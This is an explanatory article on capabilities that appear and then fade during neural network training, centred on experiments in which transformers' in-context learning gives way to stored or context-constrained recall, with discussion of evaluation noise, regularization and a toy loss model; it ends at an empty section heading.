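# Capabilities that appear and then fade during neural network training

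## What does it mean for a capability to appear and then fade?

A transient capability is an ability that a neural network gains during training and later loses, partly or fully, even as its training loss keeps falling. The best-known case involves small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Singh, Chan and colleagues found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that these networks can learn to use examples in their input and then gradually stop doing so. Researchers have since described related patterns in image generators, networks that learn arithmetic, and language model pretraining.

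### Loss, checkpoints and tests

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step of training, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss is higher when it gives the actual next token a lower probability.

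Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Pythia, a family of openly released language models, comes with 154 checkpoints per model, from step 0 to step 143,000. Anyone can run the same test on each checkpoint and plot the score against training time. Most evidence about fading capabilities consists of such curves.

The source of the test inputs matters. An in-distribution evaluation uses fresh inputs from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation uses inputs or tasks that this source does not produce. Suppose a network learns to label handwritten characters whose labels stay the same throughout training. A new sequence of these characters with their usual labels is an in-distribution test. If the experimenter randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two of the characters and shows these new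 labels in the input, the test is OOD, and the network can pass it only by using the labels in the input.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. If h is the vector as it enters the layer, then

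h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer's output is h′ + MLP(h′).

The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that every layer reads from and writes to. All the network's mechanisms have to share its limited capacity, which ranges from a few hundred numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

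The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how much weight a token should give to the tokens before it, then copies information from the heavily weighted ones. For example, in "Mary dropped her keys", one head might carry information from "Mary" to "her". Heads and MLPs combine into circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one computation.

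The most important circuit for this subject is built around the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", where such a head raises the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The later head, at the second "cat", finds a token marked this way and copies it forward. A single layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared next to each other in the training data.

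### Answers from the input and answers from the weights

In-context learning (ICL) means solving a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. Given "dax: 1, wug: 0, dax: ?", a model can answer 1 even if neither word appeared in its training data. In-weights learning (IWL) means solving a task from associations stored in the weights during training. For example, a model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without any examples in the input.

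Olsson and colleagues use the term ICL more broadly, for any benefit that a model gets from earlier text, and measure it as the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th. Most experiments on fading directly test the narrower sense, learning a task from examples.

A network can often reach the same answer by either route. If the label of a character never changes during training, and the input always includes a labelled example of it, the network can copy the label from the input or recall it from its weights. The training loss depends only on the answer, so an experimenter who wants to know which route the network takes needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) test on which the two routes give different answers. A network can also use both routes. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025)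 found in-context learning (ICL) and a strategy that relied on stored labels in the same network, and the balance between them shifted over training.

### A small example

A model's training score can improve while its ability gets worse. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions using either a general rule or memorised answers. The rule is right 90% of the time, both on old tasks (those in the training data) and on new ones. The memorised answers are right 99% of the time on old tasks but only 50% of the time on new ones, the same as chance. If the model answers a share w of the questions from memory, its percentage score is 90 + 9w on old tasks and 90 − 40w on new ones.

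| Share answered from memory (w) | Score on old tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 92.25% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 96.75% | 60% |
| 1 | 99% | 50% |

Each point gained on old tasks lowers performance on new ones by about 4.4 points. Training optimizes only for the old tasks, so it keeps increasing w even as the general ability is lost. The run looks like a success to the developer because the error rate on the training tasks has dropped from 10% to 1%.

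The same arithmetic can produce the capability's initial rise, because memorising takes time. While the stored answers are right on fewer than 90% of old tasks, a shift toward memory lowers the training score, so the network relies mostly on the rule. Once they pass 90%, the same shift raises the score. Real networks need not contain two separate strategies, and researchers disagree about whether fading requires them. But the example shows that a capability can fade without any malfunction.

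Experiments on regression support the idea of a conflict between old and new tasks. The model sees input-output pairs produced by a hidden linear rule and has to predict the next output. The hidden rules come from a fixed list. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, note that for any finite list, a model can still lower its expected training loss by specialising in the listed rules, though this raises its loss on all other rules. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, derived how the errors on listed and new rules change in kernel regression, a simpler learning method than a neural network. As the number of training samples grows, the error on listed rules falls steadily, while the error on new rules falls to a minimum and then rises. Turnbull and Simon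 find it paradoxical that models generalise here at all, because the best possible predictor for the training objective treats every input as a case of some rule on the list.

### Why abilities seemed bound to last

Before 2023, research on in-context learning (ICL) mostly assumed that once a model had trained long enough for an ability to emerge, it would keep that ability through further training as long as the loss kept falling. Singh, Chan and colleagues called this assumption persistence. Many developers relied on it when they "overtrained" small models, training them on far more data than would be the most efficient use of computing power, to get a capable model that is cheap to run. Overtraining makes sense only if the extra training does not remove abilities the model gained earlier.

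A falling loss means that the model is improving at something, but it can hide a decline in a particular ability because the loss is an average over the training data. Tasks outside those data have no weight in the average, as in the example above, and even an ability that the data do exercise may have very little. If one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and the loss on those tokens rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.0001, which a tiny improvement on more common tokens can offset. Large changes can be hard to spot for the same reason. When induction heads form in a language model, its ability to use context improves sharply, yet the overall loss curve shows only a small bump, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks.

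### Lasting falls, passing dips and noise

A capability appears and then fades when its score rises to a peak and then undergoes a lasting decline while the training loss is still falling. A drop between two checkpoints is not enough to establish this. If the loss rises too, the training run itself has gone wrong, which is a different problem. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a possible instance in Pythia 70M, a public language model and the smallest in that study. The model's strongest induction head reached a score of 0.93 for attending to the right earlier token, but late in training its score was 0.36. This score measures one mechanism in one small model, so its decline is weaker evidence than a lost ability would be.

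Other curves fall early and then recover. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop together and John then hands a drink to someone. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, which should be Mary, the name that has occurred only once. In a choice between the two names, the 160-million-parameter model started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later rose almost to the maximum. Meanwhile, its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights all dipped below chance, to 27.7% on average, so the dip was not specific to one run. The model had no ability to lose at step 0, but it went through a temporary phase of systematically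 choosing the repeated name. A researcher with no checkpoints after step 2,000 could easily have mistaken that phase for a permanent decline.

The most common reason for a drop in score is noise. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven language models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, through pretraining. Scores improved in the long run but kept rising and falling from one checkpoint to the next in eight of nine task categories, and larger models were not reliably more stable. Answers to individual questions flipped between right and wrong even late in training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, report that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. A one-point decline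 on that test is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has lost ability. Some developers average scores over neighbouring checkpoints before looking for a trend. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which follows a model's pretraining through 54 checkpoints, averages five at a time in its table of scores because, on three of the benchmarks, the variation between points reflects sampling noise as much as any real change.

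A convincing case that a capability has faded needs a drop in performance well beyond the usual variation, enough later checkpoints to rule out a recovery, and preferably the same curve in several training runs. A capability described as "lasting" is only known to have lasted until the end of the training run.

### Overfitting and catastrophic forgetting

Transience partly resembles overfitting. In the classical case, a network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples and begins to fit their accidental features. Its loss on held-out examples from the same source then rises while its training loss falls. Developers watch for this by keeping part of the data out of training as a validation set.

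Several experiments on transient capabilities have no fixed set of examples to overfit. In the regression task, the data generator picks a hidden rule from the list and then draws new random inputs and noise for each sequence, so the same sequence almost never repeats. In Turnbull and Simon's analysis, the error on fresh sequences from the listed rules falls throughout training, so an ordinary validation set, drawn from those same rules, would not reveal the fading. The result could be described as overfitting to a list of tasks instead of a list of examples. The distinction is less clear in the work of Singh, Chan and colleagues, who reused 32,000 images with fixed labels throughout training, in ever-changing combinations. Image generators usually train on a fixed collection of pictures, so they are closer to the classical case.

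Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new data damages what a network has already learned. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, and it still affects large language models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, gives the usual formal description, in which a network trains on a series of tasks and the input distribution changes from each task to the next. A common remedy is rehearsal, which mixes stored samples of the old tasks into the new training data. A transient capability fades even though the distribution stays the same throughout training. The network is still receiving the data that produced the capability, so there are no old samples to reintroduce.

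In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) stress that a model can perform worse without having lost knowledge, since a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, sometimes restores what seemed lost. Likewise, a low score at a late checkpoint does not show whether training has erased the ability or whether the weights still hold it in a form that no longer determines the output.

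## When does in-context learning fade in classification tasks?

The best evidence that in-context learning (ICL) can fade comes from a task in which a network labels pictures of handwritten characters. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed the task to find out which kinds of training data produce ICL, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Singh and colleagues then trained transformers on it for up to 100 times as many steps and found that ICL appeared and then disappeared.

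### A task with two solutions

The pictures come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Singh and colleagues normally used 1,600 of these characters as classes. Each class keeps the same numeric label throughout training.

A training sequence consists of eight labelled images and a query image, whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight images show the same character as the query. Another three show a second character, so that giving the most common label does not work. The last two show other characters. With letters standing for characters, a sequence might be: P 7, Q 12, Q 12, R 3, P 7, S 40, P 7, Q 12, P ?. The network can answer 7 by copying the label of the other Ps. It can also recall the label through in-weights learning (IWL), because P has the label 7 in every sequence.

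More than 10²⁷ different sequences are possible, and a run of 50 million steps with 32 sequences per step includes only about 1.6 billion of them.

Two tests separate the strategies:

- **The ICL test** shows four images each of two characters. One character gets the label 0 and the other gets 1, at random for each sequence, so labels stored during training are useless. The score compares only the outputs for 0 and 1, which makes chance 50%. Chan and colleagues normally used characters that they had left out of training.
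- **The IWL test** keeps the training labels, but none of the eight images shows the query's character. There is nothing to copy, and a random guess among all the labels is right about once in 1,600 tries.

The ICL test scores only the outputs 0 and 1, so a network can pass even if it gives most of its probability to the stored label. Singh and colleagues therefore tried a stricter version, which swaps the labels of two characters. If the network learned P as 7 and Q as 12 in training, the context shows P with 12 and Q with 7. When the query is P, the answer 12 comes from the context and 7 comes from the weights. With 1,600 classes, the networks gave the answer from the context less than half the time throughout training. With 12,800 classes, which the researchers made by rotating and flipping the characters, that share rose above 50% before it declined, and the decline was visible earlier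 than on the ordinary test.

A low score on the IWL test, by contrast, may understate how much the network has stored. During training, the query's character always appears among the examples, so a sequence without it is unfamiliar. The networks did better when the researchers put the correct label into the context, attached to the wrong image. This was an early sign of a hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the network relies on a stored label but needs that label to be present in the context.

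### The rise and the decline

In the standard runs, accuracy on the ICL test climbs to a peak and then gradually falls, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly rises. Meanwhile, the network labels the training sequences perfectly and its training loss keeps falling. Both runs, which used different random seeds, followed this pattern.

Chan and colleagues stopped training at 500,000 steps, before ICL peaked, so in this setting it looked permanent. They did see ICL decline with other training data, in which some sequences had no example of the query's character. A network cannot solve those sequences by copying, so it must eventually learn the labels if its loss is to keep falling. The later result is more surprising because ICL faded even though copying could solve every training sequence.

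Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with four seeds and 40 million steps, and again found that in-context learning rose early and then gradually declined. They also trained networks on sequences in which the labels 0 and 1 were swapped at random, so the networks had no fixed label to store. Every type of network they tried reached nearly 100% on the ICL test within a million steps. Those runs were too short to rule out a later decline, but they show that the networks can learn to copy almost perfectly when copying is the only solution.

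### What makes the ability stronger or longer-lived

Chan and colleagues found that ICL needs "bursty" training sequences, in which the same class appears several times, and a large number of classes. Going from 100 to 1,600 classes improved ICL and reduced IWL. This was only partly because each class came up less often, since the network with 1,600 classes had learned far fewer of the labels even after the same number of exposures per class. Giving each class several possible labels, with only one in use in any sequence, also strengthened ICL. So did using 20 drawings of each character instead of one, because the variation hampered memorising more than it hampered matching. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input one item at a time, never scored above chance on the ICL test, even with as many parameters as the transformer.

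A change that raises the peak does not always slow the decline, as the longer runs of Singh and colleagues show:

| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline of ICL |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About equally steep |
| Wider token vectors | Higher | Gentler |
| More classes | Higher | Gentler |
| More images per class (10 to 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| Moderately skewed class frequencies | Much later | Gentler |
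| Strongly skewed class frequencies | ICL never emerges | None to observe |
| Inputs made from language model tokens | Lower and earlier | Faster |

More data helps most when it adds new classes. In one comparison, two networks each trained on 256,000 images. The first had 12,800 classes with 20 images each, and the second had 1,600 classes with 160 images each. ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly in the first network. The second did worse even than a network with 1,600 classes and only 20 images each, so variation within classes helps only up to a point. More classes probably help because each one comes up less often. With 32 sequences per step, a given class is the query about once every 50 steps if there are 1,600 classes, but only once every 400 steps if there are 12,800.

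Skewed frequencies have a similar effect, because they make most classes rare. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the class with rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0 all classes are equally common. At α = 1, which is close to word frequencies in natural languages, the second class appears half as often as the first. Chan and colleagues found that a network trained at α = 1 used both strategies. It recalled the labels of the ten most common classes and used the context for new classes, but never memorised the rare ones. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning still declines at α = 1, but later. At α = 2 the most common class makes up about 60% of the data, and the network relies on stored labels from the start.

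Singh and colleagues found that ICL also fades when the images are replaced with token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and pieces of words at the input of the LLaMa language models. They grouped similar vectors into classes, one of which contained the tokens for "Britain", "England", "Madrid" and "Spanish". ICL emerged and then faded on all eight datasets, which were built from four sizes of LLaMa, though it was harder to produce with these inputs and did not emerge with one random initialisation. The networks were still small models trained to match labels, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on text.

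The evidence on depth is mixed. Singh and colleagues saw no clear trend, although ICL peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in a 12-layer one. In newer experiments by Kapl and colleagues, an ordinary 12-layer transformer kept less ICL than two alternatives of the same final depth. One applied the same four layers three times. The other started with four layers and grew to 12 early in training by duplicating some of them. The grown network behaved much like an ordinary four-layer one, and the network with repeated layers was clearly worse at recalling labels. They conclude that reusing layers favours learning from the context, sometimes at the expense of memory.

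### Penalising large weights

The most effective remedy that Singh and colleagues found was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights).

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on weights. As λ increased, in-context learning declined more gently, and at some values it did not decline at all during the runs. At those values, in-weights learning was transient instead, rising slightly and then falling. Singh and colleagues infer that copying from the context requires smaller weights overall than storing 1,600 labels, so the penalty favours copying.

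The remedy fails when the penalty is too strong. For λ above 0.0001, ICL faded again, but accuracy on the IWL test stayed at zero, so the kind of recall that test measures did not replace it. The network was too constrained to fit the task well.

Even at the right strength, regularization leaves the network with little or no in-weights learning (IWL). That is acceptable in an experiment, but a useful language model needs both stored facts and the ability to learn from its input. The only way Singh and colleagues found to keep both in one network was to stop training at the right time.

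They then applied weight decay, a closely related way of shrinking weights, to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, but lasted longer when they applied it to the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) or to the part that encodes the images. Earlier research had found that MLPs store much of what a network memorises, so this suggests that ICL lasts longer when memorising is harder.

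### Do the two strategies compete?

Singh and colleagues propose that the circuits for in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) compete for limited space in the residual stream. If so, wider token vectors should reduce the competition, and ICL did last longer in wider networks. But width might also improve ICL directly, so the researchers trained networks on data that required one strategy or the other. Extra width consistently improved IWL but not ICL, which makes reduced competition the more likely reason that ICL lasted longer.

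This evidence is indirect because the experiments did not identify the circuits or show them using the same part of the residual stream. Competition for space would also not explain why IWL replaces ICL, which already solves the task. Singh and colleagues conjecture that attention limits how low ICL can bring the loss. An attention head spreads its weight over all earlier tokens and never gives exactly zero to the irrelevant ones, so they always interfere slightly with the copied label. If copying gives the right label a probability of 99%, accuracy is perfect but the loss is still about 0.01. Storing labels in the weights could reduce that loss, and training favors even tiny reductions.

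Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain similar behaviour without any shortage of space. They studied a one-layer transformer that labels random vectors, and analysed a simplified version in which the final score is a sum of two parts:

score = score from the MLP + score from attention.

The MLP receives only the query, so it can only memorise labels. The attention head searches the context for the query and copies the label attached to it. The two parts affect each other because each learns from the error that remains in their combined output. Early in training, copying develops at a rate proportional to c/N, where N is the number of examples in the context and c is the average probability that the MLP still assigns to the wrong label. If the MLP memorises all the labels first, c falls to almost zero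 and copying never develops. If copying develops first, it removes most of the error, so memorisation continues but much more slowly.

In this model, ICL faded when Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights. Once the stored labels account for the training data, little error remains to maintain copying, and the penalty gradually weakens it. This agrees with the finding that a penalty on the MLPs protects ICL while a penalty on attention does not. It cannot fully explain the Omniglot result, because ICL also faded in the standard Omniglot runs, which had no weight penalty.

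### When memorising pays

Although these accounts differ on the mechanism, both imply that ICL should last longer when the labels are hard to memorise. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a theory on this idea in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, in which a model either recalls a label or copies one from the context, whichever has the lower expected error for that input. After n examples of a class, the avoidable part of the loss from recall is roughly proportional to log(n)/n, so it shrinks towards zero. The error from copying has a lower limit, which depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains. Recall therefore overtakes copying one class at a time, starting with the most common.

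Their experiments with small transformers fit this prediction. ICL disappeared sooner for common classes than for rare ones. It lasted longer when they raised the number of rare classes from 5 to 95, and it did not fade when they added enough noise to the inputs. These experiments compared networks trained on different amounts of data instead of following one network over time. The theory predicts fading when recall is eventually better. As Chan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not explain the main puzzle, which is why ICL fades in the task of Singh and colleagues even though ICL and recall can in principle do equally well there.

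*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) describes a replication in a much simpler network that directly varied how much there was to memorise. A transformer with one attention layer and an MLP was trained to classify points on a sphere. Five reference points divide the sphere into five classes, and the network receives 30 labelled examples but not the reference points. One attention layer is enough because each token contains both a point and its label, so the network does not first have to link the two. Training used only m different sets of reference points, and the researchers tested ICL with new sets.

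With m = 2 familiar sets, the network memorised without first developing in-context learning (ICL). With m = 4, 8 or 16, ICL appeared and then slowly faded. With m = 512 or 2,048, it persisted much better over the two million training steps. In a longer run with m = 16, accuracy on the familiar sets kept improving while accuracy on new sets fell from its peak.

The network is simple enough for its weights to show how it uses the context. At the peak of ICL, the weights resembled a solution the researchers had derived mathematically, in which every labelled example adds to the score of its own class and examples closer to the query add more. This is equivalent to one step of kernel gradient descent, a standard method for fitting a classifier, on the examples in the input. By the end of training, the weights no longer had this form. ICL can therefore fade even when it involves weighing many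 examples instead of copying the label of an exact match.

### Stable labels and reliable examples

The training data can also change how much each strategy is worth. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, gave each Omniglot character a label of 0 or 1 and showed the network two labelled images before the query, one of them of the query's character. They varied how often the labels changed during training and how often the labels in the input were correct. To see which strategy a network used, they tested it on inputs whose labels conflicted with the current ones and calculated

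ICL preference = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL),

where E_ICL is the network's error if the label in the input counts as right, and E_IWL is its error if the stored label does. A value near 1 means that the network follows the context, and a value near 0 means that it follows its weights.

Stable labels favoured in-weights learning (IWL), while changing labels favoured in-context learning (ICL) as long as the examples in the input were reliable. When the labels never changed, networks typically began with ICL and moved towards IWL. Ku and colleagues compare this shift to an experiment in which some fruit flies developed an unusual wing pattern after a heat shock. After generations of selective breeding, the pattern appeared without the shock.

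The one exception was when the labels never changed and the examples were always correct. In that case, the networks still relied mainly on ICL at the end of training. Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade under the same conditions, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. Ku and colleagues trained their networks on 6.4 million sequences, compared with up to 1.6 billion in the earlier experiments, so training may have ended before ICL declined.

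The order of the two strategies can also reverse. In a second task, networks had to predict points on a sine wave from ten examples. When the wave changed at a moderate rate during training, the networks relied on their weights first and began to use the context only later. Ku and colleagues suggest that the strategy easier to learn appears first, whether or not it is better in the long run. They measured difficulty by adding up the loss over a training run on data that strongly favoured one strategy. ICL was easier for the characters, which require only matching, and IWL was easier for the sine waves, where the network can store a single approximate curve.

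To test this explanation, they made memorising easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. Each character's label now changed about once every 2,000 steps on average, and the examples in the input were correct 95% of the time. The network preferred ICL throughout with all 1,623 characters, but with 100 it started with IWL (an ICL preference below 0.2) and later switched to ICL. Stored labels kept going out of date, which may be why the early reliance on them did not last.

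## What replaces in-context learning, and why did it emerge at all?

The original transience experiment used 12-layer networks, which are hard to analyze. In *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning (ICL) in a two-layer transformer without multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). In this network, ICL gave way to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) rather than pure in-weights learning (IWL). CIWL is a hybrid that recalls a label stored in the weights but needs that label to be present in the context. ICL and CIWL share half of their circuitry, which may explain why the network learns ICL at all when CIWL eventually replaces it.

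### Four tests for a small network

Each layer has eight attention heads, and each token is a vector of 64 numbers. The task is a shorter version of the original one, with 12,800 classes of 20 images each. Each sequence has two labelled images and a query, and one of the two images always shows the same character as the query.

Suppose the characters P, Q and R have the labels 7, 12 and 3 during training, and the query is P. Four tests tell the strategies apart:

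| Test | Context before the query P | How to read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | P 0, Q 1 | 0 is correct, and only copying gives it |
| IWL | Q 12, R 3 | 7 is correct, and only pure recall gives it |
| CIWL | Q 7, R 3 | 7 is correct, and recall gives it even if it depends on seeing the label |
| Flip | P 12, Q 7 | 12 indicates ICL, and 7 indicates a stored label |

On every test except the IWL test, the score compares only the outputs for the two labels in the context, so chance is 50%. A network with both abilities can pass the ICL and CIWL tests at the same checkpoint. The flip test shows which ability controls the output when they disagree. A score of 100% means the network follows the context, and 0% means it follows the labels from training.

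### The strategy that wins

Early in training, the flip score rises to a peak and ICL dominates. Both strategies are present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, but the balance shifts away from ICL. The flip score falls below 50% and ends at 0%, while accuracy on the CIWL test climbs to 98.7%. Other random seeds changed the timing but not the shape of the curves.

Pure recall hardly develops. In a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL test reached only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for random guessing among 12,800 labels. The weights contain the link between P and 7, but the network can use it only when a 7 is in the input.

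This dependence arises because the heads in the second layer can only copy a label that is in the context. At the end of training, they give most of their attention to the label that the query's character had in training, even if that label is now paired with a different image, and copy it to the output. Researchers call this pattern a skip-trigram, in which "... 7 ... P" leads to 7, whatever comes in between. To check that this attention determines the answer, Singh and colleagues isolated one head at a time and manually set how it divided its attention between the two labels. The predictions followed the setting almost perfectly.

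Eight small heads have to store 12,800 of these associations, and the researchers suspect the heads store them in overlapping form. Sharpening one head's attention improved that head's own answers but often made the whole network perform worse. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

The network never learns pure recall, but this does not seem to be because it lacks MLPs, which are thought to store much of what a transformer memorises. Adding MLPs gave similar curves in the main setting. Pure recall became much stronger only when there were few classes and few images. In one setting with MLPs (12,800 classes with five images each), ICL faded and then came back, so the researchers limited their claims about the final strategy to networks without MLPs.

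### One layer changes and the other stays

In-context learning in this network uses the induction circuit. A first-layer attention head adds information about each image to the label that follows it, and a second-layer head copies the label whose image matches the query.

During the switch to CIWL, the first-layer heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own, so the label 7 now carries information only about itself. The second layer still attends to the label that best matches the query, but the match no longer depends on the picture in the context. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer learns to turn each label into something like a typical image of its class, though they could not verify this directly.

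Two experiments with swapped weights locate the change:

- **Replacing the second layer.** The researchers gave every checkpoint the second-layer and output weights from the end of training. After the initial phase of training, the scores on the tests barely changed. Checkpoints from the peak of ICL still performed ICL, even with a second layer from a network that no longer did.
- **Replacing the first layer.** They gave later checkpoints the image-and-label encoding and first-layer weights of an earlier one. The later checkpoints then behaved like the earlier one.

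The final two-layer network also depends on its first layer, although a one-layer transformer can learn CIWL just as well. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second layer matches the query against reduced accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7% to 57.5%. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second layer copies reduced it to 59.3%. An induction circuit relies on the same two connections.

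### Why a losing strategy comes first

ICL and CIWL do not seem to be only rivals, because ICL was harder to learn when CIWL was impossible. Singh and colleagues trained a network from scratch on "ICL-only" data, which rule out CIWL because the labels are random in each sequence but consistent within it. The loss stayed near log 2, or about 0.69, the level they identify with guessing between the two labels in the context. The same kind of network had learned ICL quickly on the ordinary data, which also allow CIWL.

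To learn in-context learning (ICL) from ICL-only data, the network needed a working second layer. It soon learned ICL from this data when the researchers fixed its second-layer and output weights at their values from the end of an ordinary run. But the ordinary run had also gone through an ICL phase, which might have shaped those weights.

To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on "CIWL-only" data, where the correct label is always present but always beside the wrong image. They then repeated the experiment with second-layer and output weights from various points in that run. Weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into the run allowed a network to learn ICL. Earlier weights did not, presumably because the shared part had not formed yet. Later weights did not either, and the researchers think the second layer had by then become too specialised for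 CIWL.

The researchers switched checkpoints from the same CIWL-only run to the ordinary data. Early checkpoints developed ICL briefly before CIWL took over again, but late checkpoints never developed ICL.

Singh and colleagues conclude that ICL emerges because it meets three conditions:

1. It is useful, because it lowers the loss on the training data.
2. It lies close to the path towards CIWL, because both need the same second layer.
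3. It is fast, so it can develop before CIWL is complete.

They call the relationship "coopetition" because CIWL first helps ICL form and then displaces it. The third condition fits their results with fewer classes, whose labels are quicker to store. With 1,600 classes of 20 images, ICL appeared but never dominated, and with 1,600 classes of five images it did not appear.

They also tested two simpler explanations. One is that the network must pass through ICL to reach CIWL. But when they prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared and CIWL still developed at about the usual pace. Ku and colleagues ask whether early ICL might serve as a scaffold for stored answers on complex tasks. In this small network, CIWL helped ICL instead.

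The other possible explanation is that the random starting weights happened to contain most of an ICL circuit already. But when the network was retrained from the same starting weights with the three first-layer heads that ICL had relied on switched off, ICL still emerged, only slightly later.

It is less certain how far the cooperation extends to other networks. The researchers tried three standard ways of encoding token positions, and the two-layer network developed ICL with only one of them. The larger networks in Kapl and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, learned to copy randomly swapped labels within a million steps, so they evidently did not need stored labels to get started, although they had only two labels to deal with.

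### A loss function with four vectors

Singh and colleagues condensed their explanation into a small mathematical model. It has no attention and no data, only four vectors (a, b, c and d) that gradient descent adjusts towards fixed targets (a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*). Its loss is

L = (M₁ + μ) × M₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²,

where

M₁ = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖² and M₂ = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖².

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every element of one vector by every element of the next. If any vector is far from its target, the product is usually wrong, just as a circuit fails if one of its parts is missing.

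M₁ is the loss of ICL and M₂ is the loss of CIWL. The vectors b and c stand for the second layer, which both strategies use. The vectors a and d stand for the first-layer behaviour that ICL and CIWL need, respectively. Because M₁ and M₂ are multiplied, learning either strategy removes most of the loss. The constant μ gives CIWL the long-run advantage, because a loss of μ × M₂ remains when ICL is perfect and d is zero, but no loss remains when CIWL is perfect and a is zero. The last term, with strength α, penalises a and d both being non-zero, because a first-layer head cannot give its full attention to two tokens at once.

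In the simulation, a, b and c have 20 elements each and d has 160, which makes d slower to learn. Both μ and α are 0.1. The loss plateaus, then drops as a, b and c approach their targets together. After about 5,000 steps, the model has almost learned in-context learning.

The formula shows why this does not last. The force that pulls d towards its target is proportional to M₁ + μ. Once M₁ is close to zero, that force is much weaker, but μ keeps it from vanishing, so d keeps improving. The force that holds a at its target is proportional to M₂, which shrinks as d improves. Eventually that force is too weak to offset the penalty on having both, and a falls back to zero. M₁ rises again while the total loss keeps falling.

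Most of the 12 simulated runs followed this course, although a few never left the plateau. In the simulations, CIWL also gets slightly worse for a while just as ICL is nearly complete. The researchers had not noticed this in the transformer, but when they went back to its loss on the CIWL test, they found the same small setback. They do not fully understand its cause.

The model assumes CIWL's advantage through μ, so it cannot explain why CIWL has that advantage in a real network. But it does predict that when μ is zero, a perfect ICL solution has no remaining loss, so nothing moves d towards its target any more. In simulations with μ set to zero, ICL became permanently dominant.

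### A change in the data that makes ICL last

CIWL has an advantage over ICL in the transformer because it matches the query to a label that is always the same, whereas ICL has to match it to another drawing of the same character, which varies from one sequence to the next. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues changed the data so that the matching image in the context was the same drawing as the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so the labels were no easier to memorise.

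With this change, ICL emerged and persisted. The flip score rose to 100% and stayed there until the end of the run. The same happened in the larger 12-layer network from the original experiment when all three matching images were copies of the query. This evidence is somewhat weaker, because even on ordinary data the larger network's ICL had only partly faded by the end of the comparison.

The result also helps explain the earlier finding that ICL declines more steeply when each class has more images. More variation between drawings makes matching less exact, which corresponds to a higher μ in the toy model.

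### Choosing the more accurate predictor

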